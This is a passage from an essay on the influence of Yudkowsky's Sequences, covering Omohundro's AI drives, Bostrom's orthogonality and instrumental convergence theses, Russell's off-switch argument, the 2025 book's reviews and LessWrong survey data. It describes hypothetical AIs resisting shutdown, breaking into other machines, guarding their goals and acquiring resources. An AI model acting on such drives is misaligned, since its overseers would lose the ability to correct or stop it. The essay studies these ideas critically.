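Yudkowsky was right that a similar conclusion is weak evidence of copying. Another commenter made a better complaint than lack of credit, writing that the essays on free will present compatibilism without addressing the philosophers who reject it, so readers come away thinking the question is closed. Yudkowsky's theory of morality has the same problem. Muehlhauser noted that the theory resembles those of Jackson and Peter Railton closely enough to face some of the same published criticisms, but a reader who doesn't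 know those names will not find the criticisms.

The usual defence for not looking up references is that these were daily blog posts, most of them written in a few hours. Muehlhauser accepted this, and said that hunting for references would have been a poor use of Yudkowsky's time. The defence is reasonable for a post about a well-established experiment. It is weaker where Yudkowsky claimed to have settled a question on which specialists disagree, because he could not know that he had settled it without finding out what they had said.

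The essays seem new mostly in how they combine their ideas. I. J. Good had mentioned control of the machine in a proviso, and Yudkowsky made it the main subject. Biologists already knew that evolution had given people many separate drives, and Yudkowsky used this to argue that programmers could not write human values down. His work on decision theory also went beyond earlier work. The examples in *Value is Fragile* have no close match among the works Muehlhauser listed, though he called the list preliminary.

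### Omohundro and Bostrom

The physicist and computer scientist Steve Omohundro published a related argument while Yudkowsky was still writing the essays. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that advanced AIs of any design would develop certain "drives" unless their makers deliberately prevented it. The paper appeared in a conference volume the next year.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, given in March 2008, Omohundro explained the argument using a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It will try to stop anyone from switching it off, because then it could play no more chess. It will try to break into other machines, because more computers would help it play better. It will also protect its goal, because a future version with a different goal would play less chess. Omohundro compared the result to a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

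Omohundro allowed three unusual exceptions to the rule about protecting goals. An AI might have a goal that refers to its own goals, delete part of a goal to save memory, or adopt a desire for revenge to deter others from harming it. He credited the third to Carl Shulman, who later worked for the Singularity Institute. The institute had interviewed Omohundro in October 2007, according to his website, Self-Aware Systems (2009). Yudkowsky and Omohundro were therefore working in parallel but not in isolation, and the contact does not show who thought of a particular point first.

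Omohundro's argument starts from the machine's goal, whatever it is, and asks what would help to achieve it. Yudkowsky's essays mostly ask which human values a goal leaves out. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who had co-edited the volume containing Yudkowsky's AI chapter, put the two approaches together. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated two claims:

- **The orthogonality thesis:** how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want.
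- **The instrumental convergence thesis:** some intermediate aims help with so many different final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

Bostrom lists five intermediate aims: survival, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, better technology and more resources. The influence of Yudkowsky and Omohundro is easy to prove here, because Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky's passage about bug-eyed monsters and calls Omohundro's papers "pioneering".

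Bostrom stated the ideas more carefully, using "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A philosopher can therefore believe that every fully rational being would be moral and still accept the orthogonality thesis, because a machine could plan brilliantly without being rational in that fuller sense. The argument no longer needed Yudkowsky's theory of morality. Bostrom also warned that the thesis is only about which minds are possible, so it does not show that every goal would be equally easy to build.

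Bostrom disagreed with Omohundro on one point. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to remove nearly all its inconsistencies, since others could exploit them by offering bets it was certain to lose. Bostrom replied that an agent loses little by being inconsistent if it refuses to bet or never meets a clever bookmaker.

He also considered modest goals. An AI with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking the count. Each check would make it slightly more certain, so if acquiring resources had no downside and nothing else served its goal better, it would keep acquiring more. But he thought rivals of similar strength could make expansion unattractive, and that nobody yet understood how much this weakened the second thesis.

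Later writers developed the first thesis in different directions. Stuart Armstrong's paper *General purpose intelligence* defends a slightly narrower version, that superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, and that people who could build a human-level AI could give it any goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* adds a stronger claim, that a paperclip maximizer need not be especially complicated. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have to work out which plan produces the most, just as a machine paid to make them would.

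Bostrom also influenced Yudkowsky. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, which first appeared in 2003, Bostrom (2006) already argued that designers must give a superintelligence motives friendly to humans, and used a paperclip-making machine as an example of failure. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post recalled that Yudkowsky had credited Bostrom with the idea of Friendly AI.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these arguments to a much larger audience. It adapts several of Yudkowsky's examples. In one, similar to an example in *Magical Categories*, a machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. Bostrom also discussed coherent extrapolated volition at length, as one of several ways to let an AI work out what it should value. He kept Yudkowsky's assumption that one project might gain a decisive lead, but analysed it as a possibility.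 He left out most of the long discussions of quantum mechanics, zombies and the pleasures of a good future.

### Learning values instead of writing them down

If nobody can write human values down, a machine might still learn them. In 2011, Yudkowsky turned his claims about value into a conference paper. That same year, Daniel Dewey, also at the Singularity Institute, proposed an agent that would assign probabilities to many possible utility functions, rather than have a single fixed one, and revise those probabilities as it gathered evidence. Bostrom cited both of them on what he called the value-loading problem.

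Nate Soares later wrote *The Value Learning Problem* for MIRI. It discusses a system that would detect when its training examples fit more than one goal and ask its operators which one they meant. This was meant to solve the problem of the smile detector, but it leaves open how to make the system pursue the goal they name.

Yudkowsky also narrowed his own claim. The 2016 version of *Complexity of value* limits it to an AI that gets no further advice from people once its makers finish it. Such an AI would need a lot of information about what people want. An AI that could keep learning from people might start with much less.

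Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made continued learning central to his approach. He knew of Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI, which he and Peter Norvig had mentioned in the 2010 edition of their standard AI textbook. He also drew on the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. In 2014 Russell explained the danger in terms familiar to engineers. A system that optimizes some variables will often push the others to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, the result may be terrible. His argument is close to that of *Value is Fragile*, but he did not claim that a single missing value would ruin the entire future.

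In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argued that researchers should stop building machines with fixed objectives. A machine should aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from what people do. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, had shown in 2016 why uncertainty could make a machine accept being switched off. Suppose a robot is considering an action with value U to its owner. Its options are worth

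act at once: E[U]; switch itself off: 0; ask the owner first: E[max(U, 0)].

If a robot's action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10, the expected value of acting at once is 6 − 4 = 2. The expected value of asking the owner first is 6, because an owner who knows the action's true value will prevent it if it is harmful. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the decision to its owner.

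The robot's reason to defer to its owner disappears if it is certain the action is good, and weakens if the owner makes mistakes. Yudkowsky's main objection was that a machine that had learned all it could from people would no longer have a reason to defer to them. If it had started with wrong assumptions about how human behaviour reveals human preferences, it could by then be confident and wrong about what people want. Russell's approach answers the essays' complaint about incomplete instructions, but someone still has to get those assumptions right and make the system pursue human preferences at all. Researchers who train neural networks now call part of this second problem inner alignment.

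### The case restated in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for people who had never read the essays. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence using methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Two long reviews make it possible to compare the book with the earlier work. Collier wrote *More Was Possible* as a member of the rationalist community who worries about superintelligence, and Kraus wrote *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) for the legal and security site Lawfare.

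| Subject | Essays and chapters, 2006–2009 | The 2025 book |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and goals | A brilliant machine could want something pointless | The same |
| Why an AI's goals would be wrong | Its makers fail to specify human values | Training produces desires that nobody chose |
| Human evolution | Shows why human values are complicated | Shows that training need not produce the intended desires |
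| Sudden self-improvement | Central to the argument, and defended at length | Part of the story, but barely defended |
| Evidence about existing AI | Little used | Used often, with examples such as Microsoft's "Sydney" chatbot |
| What people should do | Build a Friendly AI first | Stop the research by international treaty |

Some examples from the essays reappear almost unchanged. To explain why an AI would not bother to keep people alive, Yudkowsky and Soares say that people don't bother to make sure their houses contain a prime number of stones. This recalls *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps*, in which an imaginary species cares about that kind of thing.

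The new case made by Yudkowsky and Soares uses almost nothing from the essays on probability, quantum mechanics, zombies and the meaning of "right". Yudkowsky once used psychology experiments to explain why people ignore danger, but he and Soares now use history, including leaded petrol and Chernobyl. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) answered that history is also full of predicted catastrophes that never came, and that Yudkowsky himself once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. The reviewer added that a person can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

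Collier objected that the reasons have changed while the conclusion has not. She wrote that Yudkowsky assumed in 2006 that people would design an AI's goals by hand, and argued that those goals would change as the AI improved itself. He and Soares now argue that AI is dangerous partly because engineers "grow" it without understanding it. She thought they used current AI as evidence when it helped their case and dismissed it when it didn't. For example, they mention Sydney's jealous outbursts but not that developers have since made such behaviour rare.

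Her criticism of how they use examples is fair, though she makes the change look more sudden than it was. Yudkowsky already complained about opaque neural networks in 2006, and his argument from evolution is nearly as old. But if he expected disaster from both hand-built and trained systems, the failures of today's chatbots can't be the main reason for his confidence.

Both reviewers also questioned the claim that humanity will get only one chance. Kraus asked why the first dangerous system should be so different from the one before it. If abilities improve gradually, developers might use each generation to help make the next one safe. Yudkowsky told Collier that his case does not depend on a sudden leap. But whether the results of tests on earlier systems apply to the first dangerous one depends largely on how much has changed in between. Collier complained that the book gives sudden progress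 only two sentences in its introduction.

Kraus was also unconvinced by the three chapters of fiction, in which an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Its makers do no real safety testing, there are no meaningful regulations, and nobody suspects an AI when a plague breaks out. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then companies were testing their leading models for dangerous behaviour, and outside groups such as METR were examining some of them. Kraus was right that the world would change as AI improved, but it is unclear whether the tests would catch a system like Sable.

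Other critics wanted stronger evidence. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* quotes the AI company Mechanize, which complained that the book relies on vague theory and long parables. Mechanize has an interest in the dispute because it wants to keep building AI. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, took the core claim to be that knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind tells people little about what it will want in new circumstances. His title hints at an awkward consequence, which is that the claim would also apply to humanity's descendants, since they too will live in new circumstances.

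Readers disagreed about whether the book was easier to follow than the essays. Transformer, a publication about AI, said in its *Book Review* that the book should be a wake-up call but was a chore to read. The reader who wrote *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* was glad to have a clear, simple version of the case that Yudkowsky had previously scattered over more than a million words. Collier thought the book was less coherent than Yudkowsky's earlier writing, and advised anyone who wanted the real argument to read the old blog posts.

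## What readers remember and what surveys measure

The old blog posts that Collier recommends add up to a great deal of reading, and LessWrong users have reported in a series of surveys how much of it they have done. Scott Alexander ran the early surveys. According to *2011 Survey Results* (2011), 253 of 1,090 respondents (23.2%) had read almost all of the essays, 234 had only glanced at them, and 89 (8.2%) had never looked at them. The published percentage for those who had only glanced at them is 32.5%, but 234 is 21.5% of 1,090.

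| Survey | Responses | Had never looked at the essays | Had read all or nearly all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | 8% | 23% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 10% | 26% |
| 2022 | 186 | 10% | 40% |
| 2023 | 558 | 9% | 38% |

The third column includes some people who had never heard of the essays. *2012 Survey Results* (2012) reports that 99 people learned from the survey question that the essays existed.

The share of respondents who had read nearly everything rose, but their number fell from 306 in 2012 to 73 in 2022, then rose to 211 in 2023. *2022 Survey Results* lists 3,083 responses for 2016, the most of any year, and only 61 for 2020. Casual visitors had probably stopped answering, which would leave a larger proportion of devoted readers. The surveys were also voluntary, so the figures describe only visitors to the site who were willing to respond.

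### What stayed with them

In 2022, respondents could write in the most important lesson they had learned. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* and *Making Beliefs Pay Rent* tied for first with eight votes each. In 2023, respondents named the lesson they used most often. Fourteen chose *Making Beliefs Pay Rent* and fourteen chose noticing when they are confused, a habit Yudkowsky recommended because confusion means that some belief is wrong. Five chose the planning fallacy. None of the lessons listed in either year was about AI, quantum mechanics or the fragility of value. But the questions were about useful lessons, and a person can be convinced that superintelligence is dangerous without using the idea much in daily life.

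Many respondents shared Yudkowsky's less common opinions. In 2012, 726 of them said they would take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem and 78 said they would take both, so 90% of those who chose agreed with him. An AI researcher who blogs as leogao later put the problem to ordinary Americans through a polling company. *My hobby* (leogao, 2026) reports that 46% of those who chose would take one box, about the same share as among professional philosophers.

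The 2012 respondents also gave the many-worlds interpretation an average probability of 52%. Those who could solve the Schrödinger equation gave it 54% and the others 51%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most who found many-worlds plausible had therefore not worked through the physics. They may have trusted Yudkowsky's argument or liked the idea before they read him.

On the face of it, he was less successful with AI. In 2011, 16.5% picked unfriendly AI as the catastrophe they feared most, slightly fewer than picked an engineered pandemic. In 2012, 13.5% picked unfriendly AI as the disaster most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100, while 23% picked engineered pandemics and 14.5% picked environmental collapse. Respondents who picked something else may still have worried about AI, because someone could think AI very dangerous and a pandemic slightly more likely.

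A commenter combined each person's reading, time in the community and karma (points that other users award for posts and comments) into one measure of attachment to the site. Among 822 people who took the 2011 survey, the most attached were more likely to name unfriendly AI and gave higher probabilities to many-worlds. Both results held when the commenter left out time in the community, but the measure still combined reading and karma.

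### People who work on the risks

LessWrong's surveys reach few of the people who went on to work on AI risk. In late 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds such work, invited 242 people to take a survey that lasted two or three hours, and paid them $200 each. Those invited worked on threats to humanity's long-term future or were interested in doing so, and the foundation's advisers thought their careers especially promising. The foundation received 217 replies, a response rate of about 90%.

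Respondents first listed whatever had most increased the good they expected to do. They then rated 34 organizations, authors and meeting places from "hindered my positive impact a lot" to "helped me a lot". Open Philanthropy converted these ratings into scores from −10 to +10. Finally, respondents named the three that had helped most. Rose reported in *Introduction & Takeaways* that Yudkowsky's writing, like Nick Bostrom's and Peter Singer's, was among the few items that did well on several measures. LessWrong, which respondents rated separately, did well on some measures and less well on others.

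This is the best evidence that Yudkowsky's writing influenced people who matter to the field, but it covers all his writing, including *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the long fan fiction he began in 2010. That story has brought many people to the essays. In the 2023 LessWrong survey, 28.5% of respondents had found the site through it, more than through any other route.

No item got more than 10% of the points, and the answers depended on the method. In a sample of 50 people, about a fifth gave one organization, author or meeting place as most important in a free answer but preferred a different one after seeing the list. Respondents reported negative feelings about items linked to the rationalist community more often than about other items. Rose warned that the survey mostly covered success stories, since people whom the essays had driven away from this kind of work would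 not have received an invitation.

Outside this circle, many AI researchers did not know the vocabulary. In 2024, leogao asked 38 people at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, what "AGI" stands for, and only 63% knew. With so few people, the true figure could easily be 15 points higher or lower. leogao did not ask about Yudkowsky, but people who did not know the term had probably not read the essays.

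### Whether reading improves reasoning

The most useful data come from the 2012 survey. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, added five questions to it from research on biases. One was roughly this: Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married, George is not, and we don't know whether Anne is. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her.

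LessWrong's users did better than the people in the original experiments on all four questions CFAR could compare. CFAR also divided the users into thirds by their involvement with the site, a measure that included how much of the essays they had read. Of those who answered the first three questions, 52% of the most involved third got all of them right, compared with 26% of the least involved third. The difference remained when CFAR controlled for intelligence using self-reported test scores. Involvement made no clear difference to anchoring.

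These results would look the same if the essays had taught nobody anything. Suppose that 65% of careful people get all three questions right and 13% of everyone else, and that reading changes neither figure. If careful people are more likely to stay, they might make up three-quarters of the most involved group and one-quarter of the least involved:

- most involved: 0.75 × 65% + 0.25 × 13% = 52%
- least involved: 0.25 × 65% + 0.75 × 13% = 26%

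Intelligence scores would not show this difference in care. Some regulars had also seen such puzzles before and knew they were being tested for bias. One commenter had met people through LessWrong who would probably do very well on the test but still deceived themselves about their own lives.

Readers look worse on calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. The 2011 respondents guessed when Newton published his *Principia*. On average they gave themselves a 34% chance of being close enough, and 42% were. The 2012 respondents guessed when Thomas Bayes was born, and those who were about 50% sure were right only 17% of the time. Alexander called the results "atrocious". He hoped that newcomers were to blame, so he looked separately at about 210 people with at least two years on the site and 100 karma points, but they did just as badly.

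One question per survey cannot measure calibration. Bayes was born in 1701, but many people guessed too late because his theorem seems modern. Someone who is usually well calibrated can still be wrong about Bayes. A fair test would need dozens of unrelated questions.

Later organizers have tried to do better. The 2023 survey included a test of the conjunction fallacy, which its organizer called "clumsy" in *2024 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2024). *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) included questions about how much of one thing people would trade for another, to check whether their preferences were consistent. Tests like these could show who reasons well, but to find out whether the essays helped, researchers would have to test the same people before and after reading them.

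Alexander had doubted the practical benefits from the start. In "Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great" (2009), he separated the ordinary good sense of an intelligent, scientifically educated person from whatever LessWrong's techniques added. He had gained clarity of mind from the essays, but he saw little sign that the extra techniques made people more successful, and pointed out that successful people in history had rarely studied them. He thought one reason was that people often fail to do what they know they should.

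His argument does not rule out large benefits in unusual cases, such as deciding which risks to humanity deserve attention, but in those cases people wait longest to find out whether they were right.

### The author's verdict

Yudkowsky largely agreed about the lack of practice. In his preface to the 2015 book, he wrote that his biggest mistake was not realizing that the hard part of learning to think this way is working out how to practise it. He had explained the theory but offered few exercises. He had also chosen examples from vast, abstract problems, such as quantum mechanics, where readers cannot check their opinions. Everyday problems would have been easier to practise on, because a reader can check a forecast about finishing a report by Friday.

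He thought he had written too much about rational belief and too little about rational action. He also regretted the essays' poor organization and their tone. He had openly called some ideas stupid, though he tried to argue against them first. At the time he thought contempt for something like homeopathy might wake people up, because politeness could suggest that believing in it was respectable. By 2015 he would have written more courteously.

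These are criticisms of his teaching. He did not withdraw his conclusions about AI or concede that the essays on consciousness and many-worlds were wrong. The complaint about tone matters because a reader who learns to despise an opposing view is less likely to look up the best case for it.

### Admirers, former admirers and the press

Respondents to the 2012 survey described LessWrong in 140 characters or fewer. One wrote, "Contains the great Sequences, some of Luke's posts, and very little else." Another called the site a "Robot god apocalypse cult spinoff from Harry Potter." A critic quoted in *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* found one of the community's ideas about superintelligence silly and off-putting, but thought the essays "far too useful to just toss aside".

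The former admirer who called Yudkowsky "egregiously wrong" in 2023 had once thought him right about most things. The quantum essays convinced the admirer so thoroughly that he based a case on many-worlds in his last year of high school debating. He lost confidence when he compared Yudkowsky's arguments about zombies, decision theory and animal consciousness with what specialists had written.

Some readers rejected parts of the essays but valued others. One who had followed them since they appeared on Overcoming Bias wrote that many of the psychological findings had not held up and that nobody had become noticeably more successful by reading about them. He or she still recommended the series on words, much of the series on explanations that explain nothing, and the series on giving up mistaken beliefs.

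Not all readers who took AI seriously drew Yudkowsky's conclusion. Sam Altman wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He suggested that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. If Altman was right, the essays helped create the race that Yudkowsky wanted to prevent.

Newspapers have paid more attention to the community than to its arguments. In August 2025, Cade Metz of the New York Times wrote about the rationalists under the headline "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion". A month later, Kevin Roose profiled Yudkowsky in the same paper as "A.I.'s Prophet of Doom". Many reporters that year covered the Zizians, a small breakaway group whose associates prosecutors have linked to several killings. A handful of people out of many thousands of readers is very weak evidence of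 how the essays affect readers. The religious comparison has some support among readers. In the 2022 survey, 10% said LessWrong was a cult and 27% said "maybe", though many of them were probably joking.

### Whether they would have worried anyway

People who credit the essays with their concern about AI cannot know what they would have thought without reading them. Readers who enjoy long arguments about minds and machines may already have been likely to worry. People also tend to remember their past as a good story, and "I read the Sequences and changed my career" is a better story than a gradual change with several causes.

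Many people worry about AI without having read Yudkowsky. In leogao's polls of Americans, 75% thought building superintelligent AI was a bad idea, and 57% were worried about losing control of AI. Some of them may have picked up his ideas from journalists or researchers who had read him, so the polls cannot show how much of this concern is due to his influence.

The people in the 2020 survey had other routes to the same concern. On average, they first met such ideas in 2015, the year after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. Open Philanthropy found that 13 of the 217 had discovered two sources independently, such as LessWrong and the effective altruism movement, and only later learned that the two were connected. They mentioned this without being asked, so the real number is probably higher. Without LessWrong, those people might well have reached the same work a little later through the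 other source.
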